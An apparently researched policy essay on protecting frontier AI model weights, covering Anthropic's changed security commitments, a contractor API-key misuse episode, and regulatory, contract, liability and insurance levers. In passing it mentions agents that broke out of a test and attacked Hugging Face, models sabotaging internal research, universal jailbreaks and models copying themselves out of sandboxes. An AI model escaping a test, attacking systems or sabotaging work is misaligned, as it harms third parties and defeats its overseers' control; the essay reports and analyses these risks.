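In April 2026, a few contractors at data-labelling companies exploited a flaw in a data-collection platform to get an API key, then used Anthropic's models for things outside their assigned work. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic learned of this from an outside tip, after the route had been open for several weeks. For about two of those weeks, the contractors could reach Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable models. This may be the episode that Tom's Hardware linked to the breach at Mercor.

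For two weeks, some contractors had unauthorised access to a model that Anthropic was withholding from the public. Anthropic did not discover the misuse on its own, but it contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it and closed the access route the same day. It could cut the contractors off because they had only an API key. Nobody took weights or customer data.

From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic turned off the filters that normally block dangerous questions about biology for all the contractors who give feedback on its models. These contractors, about 50,000 people, exchanged some 133 million messages with the models. The setting that turned off the filters also turned off the record of anything they would have flagged. Anthropic later searched the transcripts it had kept and found no evidence of worrying misuse.

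### From a promise to a recommendation

In September 2023, Anthropic published the first version of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. In it, the company promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk at an acceptable level.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) retained that promise. The company would test its models against capability thresholds, such as the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training make biological weapons. A model that passed a threshold, or that Anthropic couldn't show was safely below it, needed stricter safeguards, known as ASL-3. If the security safeguards weren't ready, Anthropic could use temporary measures that gave the same assurance, such as moving the weights to an isolated network. If those weren't possible, it would delete the weights.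 It would also pause training any equally capable model until the security was in place.

Anthropic estimated that meeting the standard would require roughly 5–10% of employees to work on security or closely related tasks, or 200 to 400 people at a company of 4,000.

For models that could dramatically speed up AI research, the 2025 policy required at least ASL-4 security, strong enough to stop states from stealing the weights. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, replaced that requirement:

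| For models that dramatically speed up AI research | May 2025 | Since February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own plan | At least ASL-4 security | Ambitious security research; complete logs of important AI development work; published risk reports |
| Recommendation to the industry | Adopt the same safeguards | Security roughly at SL4 |
| If the security isn't ready | Don't train or deploy the model | Delay in certain situations that depend on rivals, or if Anthropic decides to |

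Anthropic gave up a firm promise, but it had never defined what the promise required. In May 2025 it still planned to specify the ASL-4 measures in a later update. The new version's recommendation is clearer than the promise it replaced because it names a recognised security level, SL4. Zvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, welcomes the reference to SL4 but questions how Anthropic separates its own plans from what it wants everyone to do.

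The company now publishes its security plans in a Frontier Safety Roadmap and grades its own progress. It describes the roadmap's goals as ambitious but achievable, and says they aren't hard commitments. It will try not to lower goals just because it can't meet them. Public goals can still put pressure on a company, since people will notice a failure, but missing a goal doesn't stop a training run.

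### The narrower standard of May 2025

Anthropic had already weakened its security standard once. Before May 2025, ASL-3 required protection against all insiders except "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". In May, the same month it activated ASL-3, Anthropic released version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders or any insider compromised by a state.

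Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) gives the reasoning in its list of changes. For weapons, the company was mainly worried about large numbers of people using a model without safeguards. It thought a universal jailbreak, a technique that reliably gets round a model's refusals, was a more likely cause than theft. Because only a few employees might be able to steal the weights, it thought they added little to the risk. For models that can do entry-level AI research, Anthropic was worried about a model sabotaging work inside the company, which doesn't require theft.

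The argument about weapons is reasonable if an insider steals a model for one buyer. But an insider who posts the weights online gives many people a model without safeguards. How much that matters depends on how many people could take the weights, a number Anthropic hasn't published.

The forum post *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* argues that the number should include people at other companies, because a developer's weights can be no safer than the cloud providers that store them. Anthropic had promised to protect its weights against corporate espionage teams, and the post argues that this includes teams at the companies hosting them. It concludes that Anthropic probably can't stop those teams and is therefore probably in breach of its own policy.

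Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that the exclusion of sophisticated insiders addressed these concerns. The post's author took this to mean that Anthropic counts a cloud provider's staff as insiders and its executives as sophisticated ones. Anthropic's definition of sophisticated insiders seems broad enough to include those executives, and on that reading the company was keeping its promise. But counting them as insiders doesn't make it any harder for them to copy the weights.

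The timing makes it plausible that Anthropic narrowed the standard because it couldn't meet the old one, though its stated reasons are coherent and nothing published shows that it would have failed the earlier test. Failing would have meant finding temporary measures or pausing training, and a pause is damaging when rivals are close. A promise to stop work until security is good enough therefore also gives a company a reason to change what counts as good enough.

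### The argument for not acting alone

Anthropic gives a different reason for the larger change in February 2026. It argues that society's risk from AI depends on what all developers do. If one developer stops to build better protections while others carry on with weak ones, the careless developers set the pace of AI development. The developer that stopped falls behind and loses its ability to do safety research on the most capable models and to influence how others behave. The world could end up less safe than if that developer had kept going. Anthropic calls this a collective action problem, and said at the time that this situation hadn't arisen yet but was likely enough to prepare for.

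The argument is strongest for measures that stop research for months, and Anthropic doesn't use it to excuse leaving out cheap ones.

For theft, it also assumes that a thief could get an equally good model from a less careful rival. A thief can't do that when one developer is ahead. Anthropic was ahead, at least in hacking ability, when it concluded that Mythos 5 was a major advance and held it back from general release. The better a developer's unreleased models are, the less it can justify weak security by pointing to its rivals.

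### Three promises that depend on competitors

An appendix to Anthropic's policy contains its competitor-contingent commitments, which fall between promising SL4 alone and only recommending it:

| Situation | What Anthropic promises | Will it delay its models? |
|---|---|---|
| It has a highly capable model, or will very soon, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close | To require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Yes, for as long as it believes it has a significant lead |
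| It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong argument that the risk is contained | To match or exceed those competitors' overall protection | Yes, until it does |
| It has strong evidence that a competitor has a significantly better protection that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it | Not necessarily |

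The first promise makes sense because a developer in the lead can wait without falling behind. It would be hard to apply today, since several companies have models of similar ability and a developer can't easily rule out that a rival has an unreleased one.

The second requires strong evidence about every relevant competitor. If there were five, each with an independent 80% chance of having good enough protections, the chance that all five had them would be only 33%. Even if they all did, Anthropic might not find out, because companies keep most details of their security private. Anthropic acknowledges that it often won't have enough information to know whether a situation applies and will have to use its judgement.

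Developers that publish their weights make the second situation even less likely. As Anthropic describes it, containing the risk includes showing that stolen weights won't help anyone cause a catastrophe. A developer that publishes its weights would have to show that the public can use them safely without any controls. The best open-weight models are only months behind closed ones, so one such developer could soon count as a relevant competitor.

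The remaining case is a close race in which at least one serious rival has weak security. Only the third promise applies there, and it doesn't require Anthropic to wait. Competition also discourages security most in this case, so the promises that would force a delay don't apply where they would be most useful. Anthropic says it may still take precautions in other circumstances, and would "strongly consider" a pause to make its models safer.

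The first two promises also take effect only with a "highly capable" model, a term Anthropic has redefined. In February, a model qualified if it could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one. Under the July version, a model qualifies if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. It also qualifies if the pace of AI progress has doubled, for reasons that plausibly include automated research, and looks likely to increase further. If a normal year brought the equivalent of a ninefold increase in computing power, a year at double the pace would bring an 81-fold increase.

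Under the July version, Anthropic also won't count the threshold as crossed if AI tools greatly speed up research but other factors slow it down enough to keep overall progress constant. It argues that progress might then simply continue at the same rate. This is a sensible test for runaway improvement, but it is less suited to deciding when theft becomes dangerous. A rival or state could use a stolen model to speed up its own research even if the original owner's overall rate of progress hadn't changed.

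Anthropic decides for itself whether a model meets the definition. Zvi expects Anthropic and other developers to change a threshold if a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless, but also to act if a model is obviously dangerous without technically crossing it. He accepts that rules sometimes need loosening, but he thinks companies do it too easily, especially when a new model is about to trigger the rules, which defeats the purpose of agreeing on a response in advance.

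The policy does make one kind of appeal to competition harder. If Anthropic concludes that the industry is creating a high level of risk, but wants to continue partly because its own models add little to that risk, it must publish a comparison with its competitors and explain how this affected the decision. If the comparison plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report, as well as the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy. These requirements don't set a minimum level of security.

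The same critic was sceptical of Anthropic's risk reports at first but now says he was wrong, because they contain alarming information that the company didn't have to disclose. This counts in the new policy's favour, as does the fact that much of what outsiders know about the lapses in monitoring and contractor access comes from a report the policy requires. But the report only discloses weak security, while the older promise would have stopped the training of some models until security improved.

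### Other developers' policies

Written commitments on weight security are common. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found them in 11 policies. Nine policies, including those of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI, define capability levels that call for stronger safeguards.

Developers also differ a good deal in how they assess risk. xAI and Magic, a smaller developer, rely heavily on benchmark scores to decide when a model is dangerous. NVIDIA and Cohere pay more attention to risks in particular fields and don't focus only on catastrophes. If one developer responds to benchmark scores and another to expert judgement, they could raise their security at different times even with equally capable models, so it is hard for either to tell whether the other is keeping pace.

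A policy also doesn't show which security measures a company has installed. OpenAI had a safety framework throughout the summer of 2026, when its agents broke out of a test and attacked Hugging Face. Chinese developers such as the makers of Qwen release the weights of many of their models, so theft of those weights matters only before release. They still have research methods, customer data and unreleased models to protect.

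### How much of this does competition explain?

A gap is likely due to competition if the developer knows how to close it and thinks everyone should, but holds back because acting alone would take too much time. If nobody knows how to close it, technical difficulty is a better explanation. If it is quick and cheap to close, a company that cares only about profit should close it even in a race, so the cause is probably something else.

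| Gap | Most likely explanation | Main reason to think so |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic recommends SL4 but doesn't promise it | Competition | Anthropic says so |
| Neither company can reliably stop a leading state | Technical difficulty, made worse by competition | RAND judged SL5 impossible in 2024, and some of the measures that would help slow research |
| Anthropic's standard leaves out sophisticated insiders | Low perceived risk, and possibly difficulty | Anthropic's stated reasons concern the threat; the timing raises doubts |
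| Staff at cloud providers may be able to reach the weights | Dependence on other companies | The developer can't vet or supervise them itself |
| Some employees, contractors and evaluations escaped monitoring | Oversight, and too few people for a fast-growing company | Anthropic closed the contractors' route within a day of hearing about it |

The best evidence that competition discourages adoption is Anthropic's own explanation, but a company's account of its motives isn't conclusive. Citing rivals is more flattering than admitting that it doesn't know how to implement the measures or would rather spend the money elsewhere. Competition is a good explanation for not adopting the measures in the SL4 recommendation that a developer could adopt immediately if it accepted slower research, but a weaker one for those that are hard to implement.

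Rosen's list of what the companies still need is mixed in the same way. According to Mehta, she wants them to isolate their systems from outside networks, tighten control of their supply chains and restrict employees' access to sensitive information, and these changes could slow their work on new models. A developer could restrict access fairly quickly, so competition may well be the reason it doesn't go further. But it can't secure its supply chain without help from chip makers, whatever its rivals do.

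Similar ratings for two close competitors could mean that they are holding each other back, or that both have reached the limit of what companies currently know how to do. Anthropic's security effort from April 2026 is more informative, because the company accepted delays to protect Mythos without waiting for its rivals. Evidently, a developer with a valuable lead will accept some delay to protect it, even in a race.

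Lack of expertise is also part of the explanation. Rosen thinks the companies would benefit from classified assessments of the threats they face and from the government's specialist knowledge. A developer can't buy either on the open market, and it would still lack both even if all its competitors slowed down.

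## Rules, purchasing and support that change the incentives

In the earlier example, developers A and B raced for a prize worth 100, and each did 4 points better by staying insecure, whatever the other did. Governments, customers, insurers and the developers themselves can change that result. They can make security cheaper to adopt, make it more expensive to go without, or give each developer good reason to believe that its rivals are secure too.

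| Instrument | What it mainly changes for a developer |
|---|---|
| Legal requirements with inspections and fines | Going without costs more; credible inspections also show that rivals comply |
| Security conditions in government contracts | Going without costs more, if the developer wants the business |
| Certification by an industry body | More confidence in rivals |
| Threat intelligence, staff vetting, attack testing and research | Adopting costs less |
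| Liability | Going without costs more |
| Insurance | Going without costs more, if premiums depend on security |
| Agreements between developers | More confidence in rivals |

Incentives must also be large enough to outweigh the gain from staying insecure. If the prize in the example were worth $10 billion, staying insecure would be worth an extra $400 million. A regulator that caught half of all violations would need a fine of more than $800 million to offset that gain. Measures that cause less delay need smaller incentives, and the cheapest parts of the baseline need none.

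### RAND's four options

In a RAND study of other American industries, Mitch and colleagues reviewed the rules for nuclear plants, chemical sites, the electricity grid, health records, payment cards and government contractors. (The study gives the total as seven sets of rules but lists eight.) The team also interviewed 17 people from government, the AI industry and cybersecurity between January and March 2025. Few interviewees worked at AI companies at the time, and some officials were reluctant to talk because a new administration was taking office.

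There is also little public data on how secure the regulated companies are. The study can therefore describe what gets companies to comply, but it can't show which rules produced the best security. Its four options for AI come with ratings that are the researchers' judgements:

| Option | How it would work | Security | Compliance | Burden on developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government-enforced standards | Congress passes a law, and a body in the Commerce Department inspects developers and can fine or suspend them | High | High | Heavy |
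| Authorisation for federal use | Agencies buy AI only from developers that pass a security assessment | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Industry certification | A consortium sets standards, requires outside audits and publishes the results | Medium-low | Medium-low | Light |
| Voluntary cooperation | Government offers help and information, and companies choose what to adopt | Low | Low | Light |

Government-enforced standards would be strictest for models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations (individual calculations). Developers of these models would have to defend against attacks by states, report serious incidents within 72 hours and let government teams try to break in. Suggested fines range from $100,000 for a moderate violation, such as reporting an incident late, to $10 million plus perhaps $5 million a day for systemic failures. Total fines might be capped at 2% of annual revenue.

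At those rates, a developer could stay in violation for about five months before its fine reached $800 million, which would be the cap for a developer earning $40 billion a year. The proposed power to suspend training or deployment is probably a stronger threat, because it takes away the time the developer saved by cutting corners.

Critics of such rules worry about small companies. Many start-ups with fewer than 50 employees say that security requirements make it hard for them to win US defence contracts. The proposal addresses this with tiers, so that a developer whose models take less than 10²³ operations to train would only have to register them, meet basic standards and certify its own compliance. A company that can afford a training run of 10²⁶ operations isn't small. The middle tier is more of a problem for small companies, because it covers a thousandfold range, starts below the compute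 used for GPT-3 in 2020 and requires yearly audits.

Fixed compute thresholds also go out of date. If the compute needed for a given performance keeps halving every eight months, matching a model that takes 10²⁶ operations today will take about an eighth of that in two years. The new model would then fall outside the strictest tier, so regulators would have to lower the threshold regularly or test capabilities directly.

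Strict rules could also help foreign rivals that don't have to follow them. This is a weak objection to the baseline, which causes little delay, because stolen weights would help those rivals more than the delay would. The concern is more serious for measures that slow research by months, such as moving all of it onto isolated networks. A government may need to pay part of the cost of such measures or persuade other countries to adopt similar rules. A country can also cover foreign companies by applying its rules to everyone who sells there, as the EU does.

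### Lessons from nuclear power, the grid and payment cards

A company needs a licence to operate an American nuclear plant, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission can suspend or revoke it. An operator therefore can't get ahead by skipping security. The commission also requires operators to report performance figures and security-related events, and concentrates its inspections on plants with recurring or serious problems. Frontier developers need no such licence in the United States, but there are so few of them that inspectors could give each one far more attention than most regulators can give the companies they oversee.

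The electricity industry tried voluntary standards first. After a blackout in 1965 cut off more than 30 million people in Canada and the north-eastern United States, power companies set up a council to improve reliability. Some companies didn't fully follow its standards, and the council asked Congress for legal powers. Congress granted them in 2005, two years after an even larger blackout. Even an industry that writes its own rules may need the law to enforce them. It may also write rules that are too lenient, since a government review in 2019 found that the grid's cybersecurity standards left out some recognised best practices.

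Payment-card companies created a detailed security standard after widespread fraud. It works across many businesses because they all handle similar data, and a business can use a different measure if it shows that the measure achieves the same goal. However, researchers found that some compliance-scanning tools missed known flaws, and businesses with serious weaknesses sometimes received certificates, so anyone who relies on auditors also needs to test them.

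Letting companies certify themselves is worse. The Pentagon once accepted defence contractors' own statements that they met its cybersecurity rules. Auditors who checked a sample in 2019 found contractors that lacked basic protections such as multifactor authentication, which requires more than a password to log in. Many contractors now need an outside assessment before they can win a contract.

Inspections can also encourage box-ticking, as one expert told Mitch and colleagues. A developer might install every listed measure but overlook a backup that isn't on the list. Requirements that specify which attackers a developer must stop, but not how, fit RAND's security levels better and go out of date more slowly. US officials went more than ten years without updating their cybersecurity guidance for chemical sites, and some sites found it no longer relevant. But judging whether a developer's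 chosen method is good enough takes scarce expertise. A sensible compromise is to require a short list of measures, such as the baseline, and then have a skilled team try to steal the weights.

### What the current rules require

The EU's AI Act requires adequate cybersecurity for the most capable general-purpose models and the infrastructure they run on. It presumes that a model belongs in this group if training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The requirement took effect in August 2025, and under the Act's timetable the European Commission can impose fines from August 2026, up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with an annual turnover of $40 billion, the maximum fine is $1.2 billion, which is enough to outweigh the gain from staying insecure in the example.

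A code of practice from July 2025 gives companies one way to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. Companies that don't sign still have to meet the Act's requirements in some other way.

The code's security measures overlap heavily with the baseline. Under the code, developers keep a register of every device and place that holds weights, encrypt the weights, restrict which people and software can access them, and check staff backgrounds. They also run models in sandboxes to reduce the risk that a model copies itself elsewhere, and use confidential computing where appropriate. Developers can substitute other measures that achieve the same objectives, which should help the code stay useful over time.

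The code requires each developer to state which attackers its security is meant to stop, and these must include insiders and non-state outside attackers. This is close to SL3 on RAND's scale, which the code doesn't use. Anthropic's published standard leaves out sophisticated insiders, so the Commission's AI Office may have to decide how much protection against insiders is enough. The code also exempts any model less capable than one whose weights are public, since a thief would gain little by stealing it.

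California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and earn more than $500 million a year. These developers must publish and follow a framework that explains, among other things, how they secure unreleased weights and manage catastrophic risks from using models internally. SB 53 also protects employees who report serious dangers and requires a state agency to review the law's definitions every year.

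SB 53 lets each developer choose its own level of security. Because a company can be penalized for breaking its own framework, a cautious lawyer would advise it to promise less. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, far below the $800 million needed in the example. The law also counts theft of weights as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or injury, so a developer whose weights were stolen by a foreign intelligence agency might not have to report it to California.

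New York's RAISE Act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing amendments that brought it close to California's SB 53. Developers will have 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in most cases under SB 53, and a new office in New York's financial regulator will oversee the law. Penalties go up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Both state laws also face pressure from a federal task force, which a December 2025 executive order set up to challenge state AI laws in court.

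The federal government has preferred voluntary commitments. On 29 September 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of oversight:

- internal controls on models' capabilities and behaviour, including controls to stop them hacking other systems
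- an internal team that checks those controls
- an outside auditor
- an independent committee of the board

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. President Trump called the accord morally binding, but it creates no legal duties.

The accord had no dates at first. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists the deadlines that the six companies have since accepted, with SpaceX now named in place of xAI:

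| Deadline | Commitment |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form the internal team, hire the outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for the controls, and aim to hold a meeting of the board committee |

The auditors have no stated deadline. Mascellino's account of the two-page text also mentions no level of protection for weights, so one auditor could check for SL2 and another for SL3. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit the auditors. Her company sells such assessments and would benefit from stricter accreditation, but the payment-card certificates suggest her concern is justified. Microsoft and Amazon are not among the six, although other developers rely on their data centres.

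| Rule | Does it name a level of protection? | Does it cover unreleased models? | Who checks? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | It names types of attacker, but no RAND level | Yes, if the developer plans to sell the model in the EU; less clear if it is only for internal use | The AI Office can demand information and evaluate models |
| California's SB 53 | No | Yes | The attorney general can sue; no regular audits |
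| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | No | Yes | A state office receives reports; the attorney general can sue |
| White House Accord | Apparently not | Yes, it covers training | Auditors hired by the companies |

None of these rules clearly requires protection against capable nation-states. The EU code does the most to change a developer's decision, because it combines specific measures with a large possible fine. The two state laws and the accord mainly produce information. This information helps when a developer would adopt a measure if it knew its rivals had done so, but only if the published frameworks and audit results are detailed enough to compare.

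### Review before release

Another federal programme may do more for unreleased models, though much of it is secret. An executive order of 2 June 2026 created a voluntary framework for government review of "covered frontier models". According to Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026), agencies use a classified test of a model's hacking ability to decide which models are covered. Skadden advises developers in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026) to allow for up to 30 days of government access before a release.

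Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that during those 30 days, developers have to keep the model in a high-security environment, log access in detail and limit their own employees' use of it. This is unusually close to a direct requirement to protect unreleased weights. But a thief could steal the weights before the 30 days begin. A 30-day rule would have covered only about a sixth of the time that OpenAI used GPT-4 internally before its release.

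The secrecy also weakens the framework's effect on competition, because a developer can't be reassured by rivals' compliance with requirements it can't read. The *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), sent to the president on 9 September, asked him to publish the framework. Nolan reports that some developers of open-weight models don't know whether they can submit a model, and fear that customers will prefer closed models that appear to have government approval. A voluntary scheme could therefore put a small company at a disadvantage, as a mandatory one could.

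Some members of Congress want a more public system. Representative Lori Trahan, a co-sponsor of the proposed FRONTIER Act, told Nolan's publication that oversight belongs in a civilian agency "where it can be seen and questioned". A June draft from the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) explicitly mentions unauthorised copying of model weights and theft by hostile countries.

### Using government contracts

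Governments can also demand security as customers. In May 2026, the Pentagon announced agreements with eight AI companies to use their models on its classified networks, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026). The government could set conditions in such contracts without a new law, and losing one would reduce a developer's revenue and prestige.

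The threat of losing a contract works only if the contract is valuable enough. In the example with a $10 billion prize, losing a contract that brought in $500 million of profit would outweigh the gain from staying insecure, but losing one worth $50 million wouldn't. If the conditions are too strict, developers may turn down the work. Delays can also undermine the conditions. When the government's existing approval scheme for cloud services couldn't keep up, some agencies used services without approval.

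Mitch and colleagues suggest matching the security requirement to the sensitivity of the data. Developers would need the equivalent of SL1 to SL3 if their models handle personnel records, SL4 for law-enforcement data, and SL5 for secret intelligence. If the government required SL5 today, it would probably have no frontier model for its most sensitive work. A realistic contract would set a lower level now and a date for reaching SL5.

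The contract also has to cover every copy of the weights, including those used for training and research. Agencies can already use some frontier models through approved cloud services, and the developer doesn't have to apply the same controls to the systems where it builds the model. A copy on a classified network may be very well protected while the original sits on a research cluster that the contract doesn't cover, and a spy would steal the original.

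### Support that makes security cheaper

Governments can supply several things that a developer can't buy.

The first is information about attackers. People in the industry told Mitch and colleagues that government warnings were often irrelevant or hard to act on, and that they had to deal with too many agencies. One person wanted fewer technical details, which companies can often get elsewhere, and more help judging the overall threat. RAND's researchers suggest a single point of contact, security clearances for a few staff, and declassified summaries for the rest. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity Action Plan* makes coordination between government and industry one of its five pillars.

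Good threat intelligence can change a developer's decision without any fine or subsidy. In the example, A's security measures are worth 6 points to it, less than the 10 it would lose from the delay. Suppose classified evidence showed that the risk of theft was 60%, not 20%, and that the measures would cut it to 10%. The measures would then be worth 20 points, and A would adopt them on its own. The evidence might instead show that the threat is smaller than A feared, in which case A could reasonably spend less.

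Governments can also help to vet staff. Full security clearances are available only to US citizens, which is a serious limit in a field that depends on foreign-born researchers. A lighter check for links to foreign intelligence would avoid the citizenship restriction, but the agency that handles clearances would need new legal powers and already has a backlog. Developers could also submit names to the government and receive only a pass or fail for each. A similar programme for chemical sites found at least ten people with suspected links to terrorism before its legal authority expired in 2023.

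Screening can flag honest employees and can miss a foreign agent with a clean record. If it wrongly flagged 1% of a company's 4,000 employees, 40 people could lose access or their jobs, so employees would need a way to appeal. Nevo thinks better screening may also require exceptions to employment law, like those that already exist for nuclear plants.

Government teams could test AI developers' security in ways that private testers can't. Commercial teams typically spend two or three months on a test, while a team from CISA, the US civilian cybersecurity agency, spent eight months testing one federal agency. Some government teams can also use classified knowledge of how China and Russia operate. Nevo proposes quarterly exercises in which the National Security Agency, Cyber Command and the CIA attack important AI systems using unknown software flaws, physical break-ins and insiders' credentials.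 The proposal would also require developers to fix critical weaknesses quickly.

The main difficulty is finding enough people. Government teams were already short of staff, and CISA lost some of its testers in early 2025. Developers may also hesitate to show their weaknesses to an agency that could later regulate them. RAND's researchers suggest starting with joint exercises, in which the attackers work openly with the company's defenders, and agreeing beforehand on who will see the results.

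Shared standards reduce costs by saving each company from inventing its own, and they make companies' claims comparable. Mitch and colleagues compared 126 measures from RAND's SL2 to SL4 with existing standards and found that several had no detailed standard, including limits on output and monitoring of interactions with the weights. Two developers can therefore both claim to have an outbound limit when one allows 1 megabit per second and the other 100 gigabits per second. NIST has begun publishing very early drafts of AI standards to speed up the process, though a standard written too soon could lock in a poor method.

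The most ambitious support is the national effort towards SL5 that Nevo proposes. Over two or three years, several US agencies would pay for the tools that SL5 requires:

| Area | Examples of the work |
|---|---|
| Software | Finding flaws in AI companies' code, replacing insecure parts and mathematically proving that critical programs are correct |
| Hardware | Adapting the government's anti-tampering technology for AI chips, and tracing where components come from |
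| People | Screening staff, controlling their access and protecting them from threats |
| Facilities | Testing small secure sites, then building large ones that the government owns and runs with companies |
| Support | Attack testing and intelligence about threats |

Nevo wants the tools to be ready even if nobody uses all of them immediately. Developers could then keep working at full speed until the danger justified switching the protections on. This approach suits the long lead times of chips and buildings. There is also a case for subsidising the research, because a developer that paid for it alone would be giving its rivals a free benefit. However, a subsidy pays for equipment more easily than for lost time, since a data centre with no outside connection slows researchers down even if it is free. Public money would therefore help most with chips, software and vetting, and a rule or contract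 might still be needed to get developers to accept the remaining delay.

### Liability and insurance

Liability makes a developer pay for harm to other people. In the version of the example where a theft also costs outsiders 200, A's security measures save them 30, but A has no financial reason to count that saving. If courts made A pay even 14% of the outsiders' losses, the measures would be worth slightly more to A than the 10 points it loses through delay. A would then adopt them alone, without a regulator telling it how.

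This result fails if some thefts are never discovered. If only one in ten is discovered, A can expect to pay at most 10% of the harm, even if it loses every case. Victims would also have to show that the attacker used A's model and that better security would have prevented the theft, and courts are often reluctant to hold a company liable for what a criminal did. Liability is therefore most useful for preventing careless losses to criminals who use the weights openly, and least useful for preventing theft by states.

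Liability law can still undermine the excuse that nobody else is secure. In *The T.J. Hooper*, an American case from 1932, two tugboats lost their barges in a storm because they had no working radios and missed the weather reports. Few tug owners supplied radios, but the court still held these owners liable because an entire industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution. A court could treat a frontier developer that left weights on laptops the same way, even if its rivals did the same.

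A clear standard would make such cases more predictable. Since 2018, Ohio has given companies a legal defence against some data-breach claims if their security programme follows a recognised framework. A similar defence for AI developers would reward those that met the baseline. However, a company could meet the standard on paper, lose the weights anyway and leave the victims without compensation. Requiring a recent simulated attack by an outside team as a condition of the defence would reduce that risk.

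Insurance changes a developer's incentives only for losses the developer would otherwise bear. If nobody can make a developer pay for harm to outsiders, its insurer has no reason to charge for that risk. Insurance can also make developers careless unless safer ones pay lower premiums. Insurers that set premiums this way have good reason to check developers' security controls, because their own money is at stake. Many cyber insurers already ask customers about measures such as multifactor authentication.

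Insurers would struggle to price cover for the theft of a frontier model, because they have almost no past cases to learn from and a single loss could be enormous. They are also wary of covering state-backed attacks. Since 2023, the Lloyd's of London market has required its specialist cyber policies to exclude the most destructive of these. Quiet theft of weights might not trigger that exclusion, but a state's later attack using the stolen model could.

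American nuclear operators share some of the risk of accidents. Each must buy private insurance, and if an accident costs more than the insurance covers, all of them contribute to a common pool, so each has a financial reason to care about the others' safety. A similar pool for AI developers would give each a direct interest in the others' security and grounds to insist on inspections. However, the nuclear scheme also caps the industry's total liability, which leaves the public with much of the risk of the largest accidents. AI developers already have the least reason to prevent losses of that size.

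### Agreements between developers, and their legal limits

Developers could also agree to be secure without waiting for a government. A and B would both gain from such an agreement, but each would gain even more by breaking it while the other complied. To discourage this, each developer could deposit money with a neutral party and lose it if an auditor finds a violation. As with a fine, each deposit would have to be more than $800 million if the auditor caught half of all violations.

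Existing cooperation is much looser. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, share information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. This helps them defend themselves, but it doesn't commit anyone to a particular limit on outbound data or on the number of people with access.

American and European competition law forbids companies from making agreements that unfairly restrain competition. Sharing warnings about hackers is fairly safe legally, and US competition authorities said in 2014 that properly designed exchanges of cybersecurity information were unlikely to raise competition concerns. An agreement to use hardware keys or hire outside testers would probably be low-risk too, since it wouldn't stop anyone competing on price or quality.

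Agreeing to delay a model, pause training or limit research until everyone is secure is legally much riskier, because it directly limits what the companies offer. Such an agreement may be unlawful even if it is meant to improve safety. In 1978, the US Supreme Court rejected engineers' argument that banning competitive bids protected public safety. European law can permit a restrictive agreement if the companies prove that its benefits outweigh the harm and that consumers get a fair share of them. These legal limits apply to the slowest measures, for which developers most need an agreement.

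Developers can reduce the legal risk by letting an independent body write the standard, opening it to any company and having auditors report only whether each company passed. Rivals would then learn what they need to know about each other's security without seeing release plans or prices. The regular meetings under the White House Accord could lead to such a standard, but encouragement from officials doesn't by itself make an agreement lawful. Congress could pass a narrow exemption for security. It could also mandate the delay, since companies can obey the same law without making an agreement with each other.
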